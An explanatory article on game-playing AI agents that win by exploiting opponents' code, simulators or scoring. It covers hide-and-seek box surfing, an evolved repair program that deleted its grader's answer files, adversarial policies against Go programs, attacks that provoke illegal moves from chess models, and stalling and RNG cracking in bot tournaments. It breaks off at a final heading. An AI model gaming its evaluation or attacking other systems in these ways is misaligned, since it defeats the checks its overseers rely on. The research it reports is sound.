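# AI Agents That Win by Exploiting Their Opponents' Implementations

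## What it means to beat the opponent's implementation

Researchers have long had computer programs play each other at games such as chess, Go and poker, partly to measure progress. Many of these programs are agents, which observe a situation, choose an action and observe what follows. An agent usually wins because it played better, but sometimes it wins only because its opponent had a fault. The opponent's code may have run out of memory or taken too long on an unfamiliar position, or its neural network (a large mathematical function whose numbers come from training) may have misjudged something any amateur would understand. Many agents learned to play through training that rewarded wins regardless of how they came about, and such training can produce agents that specialise in exploiting other programs' faults.

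### The written game and the contest actually played

Here, a game is the contest defined by its written rules, which specify the possible states, the legal moves in each state, and who wins. A policy is a player's rule for choosing the next move. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart et al., 2020) gives the usual mathematical definition, in which a policy takes what a player can observe and assigns a probability to each legal action. To play a match, somebody has to turn this abstract policy into a working program. The implementation is everything that makes the program play: its code, the part that reads the opponent's moves, its memory and time limits, and its learned network if it has one.

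Two implementations also need a harness, the software between them that passes moves back and forth, enforces limits and declares the winner. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* announced one such system in August 2025: Game Arena, a public platform where language models (AI systems that read and write text) play each other. Google uses "harness" for the framework that connects each model to the game and enforces the rules.

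A player that crashes, runs out of time or returns an illegal move usually forfeits the game, and forfeits can decide whole matches. In the chess tournament that opened Game Arena, a model had four attempts to produce a legal move. *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1* (Pinhata, 2025) reported that Kimi K2 used up all four in each of its four games against OpenAI's o3, and that none of the games lasted more than eight moves. Kimi K2 failed because it had lost track of the pieces or of how they move, not because o3 attacked it, but o3 still reached the semifinals with a 4–0 score.

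An organiser can also run each program inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what the program can read, change or use up. The glossary entry *Sandbox*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes an environment that prevents potentially malicious software from accessing any system resource it isn't authorised to use.

The written rules, the harness and both programs together determine the contest that two programs play. The rules of chess don't cover a move that arrives in an unexpected format, but in a match between programs, the way the software handles such a move acts as a rule, whether or not the organisers thought about it.

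### Three things a winning agent can exploit

The most familiar way to beat an opponent is to exploit their strategy. A chess player who wins a piece by attacking two at once has exploited a mistake, and the same tactic works against anyone who allows it.

An agent can also exploit the simulator or the scoring. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known case, from a game of hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with walls, movable boxes and ramps. Each team had one to three members. An episode lasted 240 time steps, and the seekers could not move for the first 40% of them. After that, the hiders scored 1 while all of them were out of sight and −1 while a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers scored the opposite. The agents got no reward for handling the objects, but after about 25 million episodes the hiders were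 building shelters out of boxes and locking the boxes in place. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to get over the walls, and after 10 million more, the hiders had learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there.

The researchers thought that would be the last stage. But after a total of 380 million episodes, the seekers began to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. This was possible because an agent's movement action applied a force to its own body even when it was off the ground, so an agent gripping the box beneath it could move both. In Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, Bowen Baker said the team had not expected this "box surfing". The hiders eventually responded by locking the boxes before building anything. Baker and colleagues also mention hiders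 that fled the play area behind boxes, and agents that exploited inaccuracies in the simulated physics. OpenAI warned in its announcement of the work that agents quite often find such unintended uses of an environment.

The seekers' box surfing exploited the world that both teams shared. It would have worked just as well against hiders running on entirely different code, unless those hiders had locked the boxes.

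Scoring software has faults of the same kind. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who breed programs by mutation and selection. In one account, a system for evolving repairs to faulty software graded each candidate by comparing its output with files containing the correct answers. One candidate deleted the files, and the grading code then gave full marks to that candidate and its peers, although all of them were plainly broken.

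An implementation attack is behaviour that wins because of how the opponent's program was built. Lehman and colleagues describe a famous example, a tic-tac-toe player that won by naming squares so distant that rival programs ran out of memory.

### Self-play, best response and exploitability

Many of the strongest game-playing agents learned by self-play, as did the hide-and-seek agents. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes self-play as training in which an agent plays against copies or past versions of itself. This is attractive because the learner always has an opponent of about its own level.

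Self-play exposes an agent to only one implementation, its own. The agent may stumble on a move that crashes its code, but it gets no practice against faults in other programs and no warning of the faults other agents might find in its own.

To measure how vulnerable a policy is, game theorists imagine the worst opponent it could meet. Take a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Let $u_2(\sigma_1, \sigma_2)$ be player 2's average payoff when player 1 uses strategy $\sigma_1$ and player 2 uses $\sigma_2$ (a strategy here is the same thing as a policy). Player 2's best response to $\sigma_1$ is whichever strategy makes that payoff largest, and it earns

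$$b_2(\sigma_1) = \max_{\sigma_2} u_2(\sigma_1, \sigma_2).$$

Under perfect play by both sides, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. This situation is a Nash equilibrium, and player 2's payoff in it, $v_2^*$, is the value of the game to player 2. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) defines the exploitability of player 1's strategy as the gap between the two numbers:

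$$\varepsilon_1(\sigma_1) = b_2(\sigma_1) - v_2^*.$$

In rock-paper-scissors, for example, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, the value of the game is 0. If player 1 chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the opponent's best response is to play paper always, which wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average of 0.25. Player 1's exploitability is therefore 0.25. A player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1, the maximum.

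Timbers and colleagues average this quantity over both players. The two values of the game cancel in the sum because one is the negative of the other, so the average can be calculated from the two best-response payoffs without solving the game first. Those payoffs are still hard to calculate exactly, because that requires going through the whole tree of possible games, and two-player no-limit Texas hold'em poker has roughly $10^{160}$ decision points. Timbers and colleagues instead froze the policy they wanted to examine, which turns the game into a one-player problem, and trained a second agent to beat it. The second agent's gain is a lower bound on what a perfect opponent could gain.

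They also point out that exploitability doesn't measure how hard a weakness is to find. A strong chess program that loses to one very clever line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns, since the right opponent beats either of them every time. Telling them apart requires measuring how much training it takes to find the weakness.

Exploitability omits crashes for a more basic reason. The formula takes a maximum over policies, and a policy assigns probabilities only to legal actions, which don't include crashing or running out of time. A program could therefore follow an equilibrium strategy, with an exploitability of zero, and still lose every match to an opponent whose third move sends the program's input-reading code into an endless loop.

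One can repair the theory by defining a larger game in which the players choose whole programs and the payoffs are the results the harness reports, so a crash counts like any other loss. But calculating anything about this game would require a model of the harness and the opponent's program that is accurate down to the program's memory use, and usually the only model that accurate is the software itself.

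### Telling an implementation attack from good play

Training an agent to win can favor crashing opponents over outplaying them. Suppose honest play wins 55% of matches against a fixed field of opponents. Another style opens with an odd but legal move that wins by crashing 70% of those opponents and loses to the other 30%. A developer who keeps whichever style wins most will keep the one with the odd move.

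Suppose the developer then breeds programs over many generations, with each program leaving descendants in proportion to its wins, and one program in a hundred starts out with the odd move. The share of programs with the odd move, relative to honest players, grows by a factor of 70/55, about 1.27, in each generation. After twenty generations, they make up more than half the population. The average win rate rises throughout, even though these programs never beat an opponent that doesn't crash. The odd move stops being an advantage only when fewer than 55% of opponents are vulnerable.

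The example suggests testing whether the behaviour still works against an equally strong player built differently. Honest play still works, but the odd move fails against an equally strong program with sounder code.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) uses a closely related test. It looks for an attacker that beats its victim but loses to a third player that the victim beats. This cycle is a sign that the attacker has found a particular weakness in the victim rather than simply become strong.

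The test is approximate. "Equally strong" has to mean against ordinary opponents, which takes many matches to establish, and "built differently" is a matter of degree. The attack that Wang and colleagues trained against the Go program KataGo also worked, without further training, against other superhuman Go programs. Two programs can share a fault because their developers used the same code library or a similar training method, and a behaviour that exploits the shared fault will still work against the new opponent. A useful test therefore needs several dissimilar opponents, and the result will often be a drop in the win rate rather than a yes or no.

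Taken literally, the test even counts playing paper against a program that always plays rock as beating the implementation, because a program that always plays scissors is exactly as good. For habits this simple, it is probably not worth distinguishing strategy from implementation.

The distinction between outplaying an opponent and exploiting its implementation matters more when the opponent is a neural network. There are good reasons to treat a learned network as part of the implementation. A Go network's weights come from one training run of one design, not from the rules of Go, and another run can produce a player of similar strength with different blind spots. Some of the failures also look much more like malfunctions than like being outplayed. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated robot that lost most of its matches to an opponent lying crumpled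 on the ground, and won nearly all of them once it could no longer see that opponent.

Some people would call all of this ordinary play, with some justification. Both sides make legal moves, and the attacker wins under the rules. Human players also prepare for particular opponents. People who beat the older chess computers often steered for slow positions where the danger lay further ahead than the machine could search, and that was good chess by most standards. The formula for exploitability is also consistent with this view, since it includes the full loss from a provoked blunder but leaves out crashes.

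Still, both the crash and the blunder can disappear when the opponent changes, even if the game stays the same, so a win rate that depends on either one is a poor guide to results against the next opponent. A programmer can often fix the crash by changing a few lines of code, but the blunder comes from a network, which has no such lines to change.

The rules of some games encourage players to interfere with each other. Game Arena has included one such game, Werewolf, since February 2026, when *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) introduced it as a team game that language models play entirely in conversation. Players are expected to mislead rival models, but it is much less clear how to classify a message that a rival obeys as if its own operator had written it.

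In Core War, a programming game from 1984, the whole object is to make the opponent's program crash, so doing this counts as ordinary good play. Players write short programs called warriors in a simple machine language, and a simulator places them at random in one circular memory, typically of 8,000 cells. The warriors take turns executing one instruction each, and the last one running wins. The memory does not separate code from data, so any warrior can overwrite any other, and one that executes a planted "DAT" instruction loses the process that ran it. Some warriors scatter these instructions through the memory, some copy themselves to many places, and some search for the opponent before attacking. Damaging the real computer that runs the simulation would not count as ordinary play.

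In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write and mutate warriors, and selected the ones that did best. When they optimised each warrior against a single opponent, the resulting collection defeated or matched 283 of 294 human-written warriors, but any one warrior defeated only about 28% of them, because each was specialised to the opponent it trained against. When every new warrior had to face all the earlier champions together, later warriors did better against human-written programs not used in training.

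## Moves the opponent's program cannot process

Core War programs can overwrite each other because they share a memory. In most games, the two programs share nothing except the moves that the harness passes between them, so a program can attack its opponent's code only through those moves. The receiving program has to store each move, interpret it and produce a legal reply, and it can fail at any of these steps even when the move is legal.

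### A square too far away to store

The tic-tac-toe player that made its rivals run out of memory was an entry in a class competition. According to Lehman and colleagues, the final project in Risto Miikkulainen's 1997 graduate course in artificial intelligence at the University of Texas at Austin was five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. Students could use any technique, and most wrote programs that searched ahead through possible moves. One entry instead used neuroevolution, which evolves neural networks through mutation and selection.

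The network took the board as input and output the coordinates of its next move. Its output units used an exponential function, so a unit whose incoming signals added up to $z$ produced a number proportional to $e^z$. This let the network select both near and distant squares. Raising the sum from 2 to 12, for example, raises $e^z$ from about 7 to about 163,000, so a modest change inside the network could shift the move by an enormous distance.

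Networks that opened with a very distant square won often. The other programs enlarged their stored board to include each new move, and this one made them run out of memory, crash and forfeit the match. If a program stores every square in between, a board with 163,000 squares on each side takes about 26 billion bytes at one byte per square, far more than any student's computer could hold in 1997.

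The distant square was a nearly worthless tic-tac-toe move, because it couldn't form a row with anything and gave the opponent a free turn. A rival that stored only a list of the occupied squares would have added one entry and played on with an advantage. Lehman and colleagues call these moves "non-existent", although every square exists on an infinite board and the rivals' programs tried to process the moves rather than reject them.

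The story is a recollection rather than an experiment. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for anecdotes through mailing lists and chose the best from 90 submissions. This one includes no win rates or count of crashed programs, so it is good evidence that selection can find such an attack, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

### Poker bets between the sizes a program knows

Poker has a subtler version of the problem, with much better measurements. In heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, two players hold two private cards each and bet in four rounds while five shared cards appear on the table. A player can bet any number of chips up to all they have left. This makes the game far too large to solve directly, so for years the best programs solved a smaller version in advance. They grouped similar hands and allowed only a few bet sizes, usually fractions of the pot (the chips already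 at stake). In a common version, players could only fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or go all-in.

Real opponents can still bet any amount, so the program has to treat an unlisted bet as one of the listed ones, a step researchers call action translation. The obvious method is to round to the nearest listed size. *Probabilistic State Translation in Extensive Games with Large Action Sets* (Schnizlein, Bowling and Szafron, 2009) explains why this is dangerous.

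Programs of the time measured closeness by ratio, which puts the boundary between two listed bets at the square root of their product. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips and the players have 1,600 left. The boundary between a pot-sized bet and an all-in bet is then $\sqrt{100 \times 1600} = 400$. If the program counts a check as a bet of 1 chip, the lower boundary is 10, and it responds the same way to every bet between 10 and 400. An opponent who knows this can bet close to 400 with a strong hand and close to 10 with a weak one. The opponent then wins larger pots and loses smaller ones, and the program never reacts to the pattern.

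The opponent doesn't need to know anything else about the program's strategy. Schnizlein and colleagues developed a way to estimate a program's boundaries accurately within 100 hands. They considered the grouping of cards harder to exploit, because players control the size of their bets but not which cards come up.

To show how bad the problem was, they wrote a player that ignored its own cards. After the first three shared cards appeared, if the opponent hadn't bet first, it made the largest bet the opponent would still treat as pot-sized. In the next round it made the smallest bet that would count as all-in. The opponent's strategy was now based on a much smaller pot than the real one, so it folded too often, and when it did call, the attacker had risked less than its whole stack. This player won an average of $27.01 a hand in a game with compulsory opening bets of $1 and $2. In the previous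 year's computer poker competition, the winner had beaten the runner-up by $0.22 a hand.

Schnizlein and colleagues proposed choosing at random between the two nearest listed sizes, with the closer one more likely. Against a program that did this, the card-blind player lost $5.66 a hand. A more careful attacker, which copied the program's strategy but bet larger with its better hands, won $5.42 a hand against rounding and still won $1.50 a hand against the randomised method.

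### A formula for randomising

Ganzfried and Sandholm, in *Action Translation in Extensive-Form Games with Large Action Spaces* (2013), gave the randomised approach a better theoretical basis. Let $x$ be the opponent's bet as a fraction of the pot, and let $A$ and $B$ be the nearest listed sizes below and above it. Their program treats the bet as $A$ with probability

$$f(x) = \frac{(B-x)(1+A)}{(B-A)(1+x)}$$

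and as $B$ otherwise. If the listed sizes are half the pot and the whole pot, a bet of 0.8 times the pot counts as the smaller one with probability

$$\frac{(1-0.8)(1+0.5)}{(1-0.5)(1+0.8)} = \frac{0.3}{0.9} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

Under simple rounding by ratio, the same bet would always count as a full pot.

The formula comes from exact solutions to simplified poker games, and one such game is enough to derive it. Player 1 knows whether their hand wins or loses and bets $x$ into a pot of 1, and player 2 calls or folds. If player 2 calls with probability $c$, a bluff gains 1 with probability $1-c$ and loses $x$ with probability $c$. Bluffing breaks even when $1-c = cx$, so player 2 should call with probability $1/(1+x)$.

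A program that has solved the game only for $A$ and $B$ knows the calling probabilities $1/(1+A)$ and $1/(1+B)$. To call at the right rate for $x$, it has to mix them so that

$$\frac{f(x)}{1+A} + \frac{1-f(x)}{1+B} = \frac{1}{1+x},$$

and solving for $f(x)$ gives the formula above. In the example, the program calls two thirds of the time when it treats the bet as half the pot and half the time when it treats it as the whole pot. The mixture comes to 5/9, which is exactly $1/(1+0.8)$.

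The calling rate is only one part of a real poker hand, though, and randomising can't correct a wrong pot size later in the same hand. The program Claudico used this formula in April and May 2015, when it played 80,000 hands against four leading professionals and lost by 732,713 chips, or about 0.09 big blinds per hand. (The big blind, the larger of the two compulsory opening bets, was 100 chips.) Ganzfried (2015), one of Claudico's creators, traced two of its worst hands to translation in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*.

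In one hand, Claudico had put in nearly 10,000 of its 20,000 chips, but it had treated a raise as smaller than it was, so it looked up a strategy for having put in only about 7,000. It folded a hand that needed to win only about a quarter of the time to justify a call. In the other, an opponent raised by slightly less than the smallest listed raise, and the formula gave Claudico about a 3% chance of treating this as a call. It did so, and later folded a good hand after putting in about three quarters of its chips.

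Ganzfried and Doug Polk, one of the professionals, reviewed the logs of these hands together and agreed that both folds would have been reasonable if the pot had been the size Claudico's strategy assumed. Ganzfried had the impression that Polk considered this mismatch the program's biggest weakness. Each error was improbable, but such errors can add up against people who bet odd amounts on purpose.

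### Measuring the loss

Two hands are also only anecdotal evidence, and match results depend on who is playing. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced local best response, a quick test that gives a lower bound on a poker program's exploitability.

The tester needs the program's strategy, which is the probability that the program takes each action with each possible hand. It first treats every hand the program could hold as equally likely. After each of the program's actions, it uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to hands with which the program would often have acted that way. It then chooses the action with the highest expected winnings, assuming that if the program doesn't fold immediately, nobody will bet again.

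Lisý and Bowling tested two older programs from the University of Alberta and the second- and third-placed programs from the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition. Each lost more than 3 big blinds per hand, whereas a player who folds every hand immediately loses only 0.75. The competition had not revealed this weakness, even though the losses were more than a hundred times larger than the margins in matches between its top three programs, which were all less than 0.024 big blinds per hand.

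The main cause of this loss, however, was the grouping of cards, not unusual bets. The two Alberta programs lost about as much when the tester used only the bet sizes on their own lists, which require no translation. Schnizlein and colleagues may therefore have been too optimistic about how hard the grouping was to exploit, at least for an opponent with access to the strategy.

Lisý and Bowling isolated the effect of bet sizes with a program that distinguished every possible hand but knew only the four basic actions. A perfect opponent limited to those actions could win just 0.09 big blinds per hand. When the tester could choose from 56 bet sizes, it won 2.40 against rounding and 1.98 against randomised translation. With only fold, call, all-in and four unlisted bet sizes, it still won 1.85 against rounding. Randomising clearly leaves most of the loss, though the difference between 2.40 and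 1.98 doesn't measure its benefit exactly because both figures are lower bounds. Adding more bet sizes to the list would help, but it enlarges the game the program has to solve, and designers usually compensate by grouping the cards more coarsely.

### Solving again during play

Later programs mostly avoided translation by calculating a new response to the bet the opponent actually made. This is harder in poker than in chess, because the best play from a given point can depend on parts of the game the players never reached. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, illustrate this with a coin that only player 1 can see. Player 1 can sell the coin or let player 2 guess which side it shows. Selling earns player 1 an average of $0.50 if the coin shows heads and −$0.50 if it shows tails. If player 2 guesses instead, player 1 wins $1 for a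 wrong guess and loses $1 for a right one. Player 2 should guess heads 25% of the time. If the two selling prices are swapped, that rises to 75%, even though the payoffs for guessing are the same.

A poker program therefore has to account for what the opponent could have earned by acting differently. Brown and Sandholm's method starts from a precomputed strategy for the simplified game. When the opponent makes an unlisted bet, the program sets up a smaller game that begins with that bet. It uses the original strategy to estimate how much each hand the opponent might hold was worth before the bet, and it lets the opponent in the new game take that amount instead of playing on. This pushes the solution towards responses that don't make the unlisted bet more profitable than the alternatives. The program repeats the process for any later unlisted bet.

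The test used a reduced form of hold'em in which one player could bet 0.5, 0.75 or 1 times the pot and the other had solved the game without the 0.75 bet. With Ganzfried and Sandholm's formula, the second player's exploitability was 1.465 big blinds per hand. The one missing bet size was enough to make that player more exploitable than someone who folds every hand in full-scale hold'em. The various forms of solving again reduced the figure to between 0.119 and 0.150, roughly a tenth as much.

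Brown and Sandholm's program Libratus used the method from the third betting round onwards. In January 2017 it beat four top professionals by 0.147 big blinds per hand over 120,000 hands. Claudico had also recalculated its strategy during play, but only in the fourth and last round, when it might already have lost the hand by misjudging the pot. *DeepStack* (2017) describes a program that went further by solving again every time it had to act, without ever storing a strategy for the whole game.

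Libratus also differed from Claudico in other ways, so its victory over the professionals doesn't prove that solving again was the reason it won. The controlled comparison in the smaller game is better evidence. Solving again takes time during the match, so a program that relies on it needs a time limit that lets it finish.

### Legal chess moves that provoke illegal replies

A poker program that misinterprets a bet still makes a legal reply. Some chess-playing neural networks may reply with an illegal move, because they learned only from lists of moves, without being given the rules. Such a network is a sequence model, which uses the moves so far to assign a probability to every possible next move, just as a language model predicts the next word.

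Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, built an opponent that looks for legal moves likely to provoke an illegal reply. Let $s$ be the moves so far, $W(s)$ the set of legal next moves, and $M(b \mid s)$ the probability that the model assigns to move $b$. The attacker plays White and chooses

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in W(s)} \; \max_{b \notin W(sa)} M(b \mid sa),$$

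where $sa$ means the game so far with $a$ added. In practice, the attacker tries out each of its legal moves, runs the model to see how it would reply, and notes the probability of the likeliest illegal reply. It then plays the move for which this number is highest. Nothing in the calculation rewards good chess, so an ordinary chess engine, which has the rules in its code, would probably beat this attacker easily.

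Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 models, each with 86 million parameters and a design similar to GPT-2, an early language model. They used six sets of training games, three of random legal moves and three of serious play by people or chess engines. Some models learned to predict the next move, and others learned to spread their probability evenly over all legal moves. Half of each kind also learned to report the position of the pieces. On ordinary games they hadn't seen before, the models trained on the largest sets made legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time.

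Each test began with one of 1,000 openings from the model's own training games, and the model then always played its most likely move. Four simpler methods of choosing White's moves served as baselines. The table gives the failure rate, as a percentage of games, of models trained only to predict the next move. The last two columns use the same model, but games in the last column start from 60 random legal moves, 30 by each side.

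| How White chooses its moves | 500,000 random games | 10 million random games | 16 million human games | Human games, random opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest to provoke an illegal reply | 99.6 | 97.2 | 38–39 | 86.4 |
| Random legal move | 95.4 | 67.3 | 10.7 | 49.5 |
| Legal move the model itself finds likeliest | 41.9 | 17.2 | 28.7 | 35.1 |
| Legal move the model finds least likely | 94.6 | 51.6 | about 7 | 37.4 |
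| Most misleading about where the pieces are | 88.6 | 54.1 | about 6 | 24.5 |

Training on more data made the models sturdier, but every model still had the fault. The model trained on human games looks much safer than the others when the opening is familiar, but not when it is unfamiliar. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that this model hasn't learned the rules in a general form. They suggest it usually stays close to the kind of positions it has seen because it predicts good moves as well as legal ones.

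The test also counted a failure when the model wrongly predicted that the game was over. For the model trained on 10 million random games, the attack produced an illegal move in 44.5% of games and a false ending in 50.2%. A harness would have to handle a player that stops moving mid-game, probably by declaring a forfeit.

The models could also fail without any attack. When the model trained on human games chose the moves for both sides, 42.7% of games ended in an error. That figure includes errors by White, so it can't be compared directly with the 38–39% in the table, but it suggests that in familiar openings the attack added little to the model's own error rate. The evidence that the attack works is much stronger after random openings, where it caused failures in 86.4% of games, compared with 49.5% for the next best method.

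Models trained to spread their probability over all legal moves had a different weakness that an opponent could exploit just by prolonging the game. No training game was longer than 150 moves, counting both players' moves, and many of these models broke down abruptly after that point. Those trained on the largest sets failed in roughly 85 to 93% of games, even against random moves.

Even when the networks make these errors, they often contain correct information about the position, but it seems to have little influence on their choice of move. Balogh and Jelasity trained a simple classifier to read the location of the pieces from each network's internal activity, and the classifier was often right when the model's move was wrong. In one of the models trained on human games, only 2.3% of the illegal moves provoked by the most misleading play would have been legal on the board that the classifier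 predicted.

They then repeated the experiment with 24 models of a newer design, based on Meta's LLaMA, and the attack again succeeded against all of them. But the attacker calculated its moves separately for each model, so this doesn't show that a move that breaks one model would break another. The method also requires the model's probabilities for moves it hasn't played yet, which an ordinary opponent in a tournament wouldn't have unless it could run a copy of the model.

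### Accepted moves and untested assumptions

In all three games, the attacker's move was legal but violated an assumption in the opponent's design. The tic-tac-toe programs could handle a larger board only if it didn't grow too much at once. The poker programs relied on unlisted bets being similar enough to listed ones. Researchers had known since at least 2009 that this was risky, but the competition never measured how large the losses could be. The chess models had only encountered games similar in style and length to their training data. Ordinary opponents rarely go far outside these limits, so a program can have an excellent record against them and still be easy to break.

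An organiser can't easily forbid the unusual moves without changing the game. A maximum board size would have protected the students' programs, but the board would no longer have been infinite, and a fixed list of bets would mean that the poker was no longer no-limit. Usually the developer of the vulnerable program has to fix it, and some fixes are much easier than others. Storing only the occupied squares takes a few lines of code. For the chess models, a developer could add a filter that discards illegal moves, which would prevent most of the forfeits but wouldn't help the network track the position more accurately. In poker, the fix was a new method of play that needs substantial computing time in every hand. A program can also lose by running out of time, as happens when two programs try to simulate each other and neither finishes.

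## Programs that read, simulate or alter one another

Two programs can simulate each other only if each has the other's code. Most tournaments keep the code private, but hobbyists have run several contests in which every entry could read or run its opponent. They were mainly interested in cooperation, since a program that can inspect another can check whether it will cooperate in return. But a program that runs its opponent's code is much easier to attack than one that only receives moves.

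### Cooperating with a program whose code is visible

Most of these contests used the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In one common version, each player scores 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 3 and the cooperator 0. Defecting earns one point more whatever the other player does, so two selfish players who meet once will both defect and score 1 each.

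*Program Equilibrium* (2004), by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz, analyses games in which the players submit programs and each program receives the other's source code. One such program compares the two texts, cooperates if they are identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both score 2. If one player switches to any other program, the texts no longer match, so the opponent's program defects and the player who switched scores at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

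This arrangement is fragile, because an extra space or a renamed variable ends the cooperation. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses proofs instead. Its FairBot cooperates if it can prove, in a formal system of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It isn't obvious that two FairBots would ever cooperate, since each one's cooperation seems to depend on the other's.

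Two FairBots cooperate with each other because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Let $P$ be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If the formal system proves $P$, then each FairBot finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate and $P$ is true. The system can carry out this argument itself, so it proves that if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true. Löb's theorem states that any system that proves this also proves $P$. Both programs therefore find a proof and cooperate, even if their code is quite different. FairBot also never cooperates with a defector, as long as the formal system proves only true statements.

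A real program would have to stop searching for a proof at some point, and proving things about unfamiliar code is usually hard. Most contestants who wanted to predict an opponent tried running its code instead.

### Why mutual simulation never finishes

Suppose program A runs program B to see what it will do, and B does the same with A. Let $T_A$ and $T_B$ be their running times, and let $a$ and $b$ be the time each spends on its own work. Then

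$$T_A = a + T_B \quad\text{and}\quad T_B = b + T_A,$$

which together give $T_A = a + b + T_A$. No finite running time satisfies this, because $a$ and $b$ are greater than zero. In practice, A starts a copy of B, which starts a copy of A, and so on until the computer runs out of time or memory.

A program can avoid an infinite chain of simulations by simulating its opponent in a different match. JusticeBot, for example, cooperates if its opponent would cooperate with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates. An opponent can exploit this by cooperating with CooperateBot but defecting against JusticeBot.

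Another solution is for each program to cooperate occasionally without simulating its opponent. If each does this with a probability of 1%, the chain of simulations ends after 100 programs on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each of the others copies the move of the program it simulates, so the first two programs also cooperate. A program that always defects can exploit this method in only 1% of matches. The chain can still take too long, and a program that stops it with a timer is vulnerable to a deliberately slow opponent.

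### Stalling the simulators

Stalling became a practical question in 2013, when Alex Mennen ran a prisoner's dilemma tournament on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI. Entrants submitted 21 programs written in the programming language Scheme. Each program played every other program once and had ten seconds to read its opponent's code and return a move.

If a program crashed, ran out of time or returned something other than "cooperate" or "defect", Mennen scored it as if it had cooperated but scored its opponent as if the program had defected. A defector therefore scored 3 against a cooperator but only 1 against a program that failed to answer. Mennen wanted to prevent anyone from gaining by failing to answer or by making an opponent fail.

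The rule didn't fully remove the incentive. If a program would otherwise defect, making it time out doesn't raise the attacker's score, but it lowers the victim's from 1 to 0, which helps in a tournament where only the ranking matters. A participant pointed this out before the contest.

An entrant called Quinn acted on the same idea, submitting a program that cooperated with CooperateBot but waited nine seconds before defecting against any other opponent. An opponent that ran this program twice would use up its ten seconds unless it had its own timer, as several entries did. Quinn expected opponents that tested the program this thoroughly to defect anyway, so thought the delay would do no harm.

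In at least one match, it may have been a mistake. One entry timed out against Quinn's program but cooperated with another program that defected against everyone. If that entry had also cooperated with Quinn's program, Quinn would have scored 3 instead of 1.

Quinn's program scored 33 points in the official tournament, and the winner, Margaret Sy's, scored 39. But chance played a large part, since three entries that only cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28. When another participant ran the tournament 100 more times, Quinn's program had the highest average, 37.08. The program that defected against everyone came second with 36.15, and Sy's averaged 34.95. Stalling can't have added to Quinn's points, so the high average probably came from defecting against programs that were easy to fool, while stalling kept some rivals' scores down.

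Simulation also caused unplanned failures. The entry by a participant called nshepperd crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that ran other code, because it set up the simulation incorrectly. While investigating the crashes afterwards, nshepperd realised that simulated code could change definitions that the simulating program relied on, and might even force that program to cooperate. No entry had tried this, but somebody used a similar attack seven years later.

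The next tournament, in 2014, let programs run their opponents but not read them, and matches lasted 100 turns. Before the deadline, one participant wrote a program called TrollBot to test a more serious entry, and found that it always beat one of the organiser's sample programs by 500 points to 0. Both programs put time limits on their simulations, so one timer could run inside another. The harness's timing function caught every error signal, including those meant for a different timer, which kept the programs from stopping when they should have. TrollBot's author had found an attack on the sample program's implementation by accident, and needed help from other participants to work out why it succeeded.

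### Predicting a random player

The three highest-scoring programs in the official results of the 2013 tournament ignored their opponents' code and chose at random. Running a random player's code in advance doesn't reveal what it will choose in the real match, as long as the random numbers are unpredictable.

Computers usually produce random numbers with a formula. A pseudorandom number generator stores an internal state, uses it to calculate the next number, then updates the state in a fixed way. The output looks random, but anyone who can work out the state from earlier numbers can calculate all the later ones.

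In 1999, Darse Billings of the University of Alberta organised an international programming competition in rock-paper-scissors, also known as RoShamBo. A player who chooses each option at random a third of the time breaks even on average against every opponent, so its exploitability is zero. In *RoShamBo Programming Competition*, posted to an internet newsgroup, Billings (1999) told entrants that cracking the random number generator was against the spirit of the contest, as was tampering with the tournament program or with other players' records. In another message that day, he announced that Tim Dierks's program Nostradamus had reverse-engineered the generator and scored 100% against the random player.

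The random player lost every time despite its perfect strategy, because its moves came from a formula that Nostradamus could reproduce. Nostradamus would only have broken even if the player had used the same strategy with unpredictable numbers.

Billings treated the feat as a joke and named Dierks the winner of an unofficial "supermodified" class, but kept Nostradamus out of the official event and said he might replace the generator. He also wanted to reproduce the results, so he required entrants who wrote their own generators to start them from a fixed number. But this meant that those generators would produce the same sequence every time they started.

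Junghanns's *Rock-Paper-Scissors* was a notice about the second competition, posted on the news site Slashdot in June 2000. A reader commenting on it remembered that the contest's website had a section on cheating programs. One of them had won all 1,000 turns against the random player, which fits Billings's description of Nostradamus. According to ICGA's *Roshambo*, the official winner in 1999 was Dan Egnor's Iocaine Powder.

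### The Darwin Game

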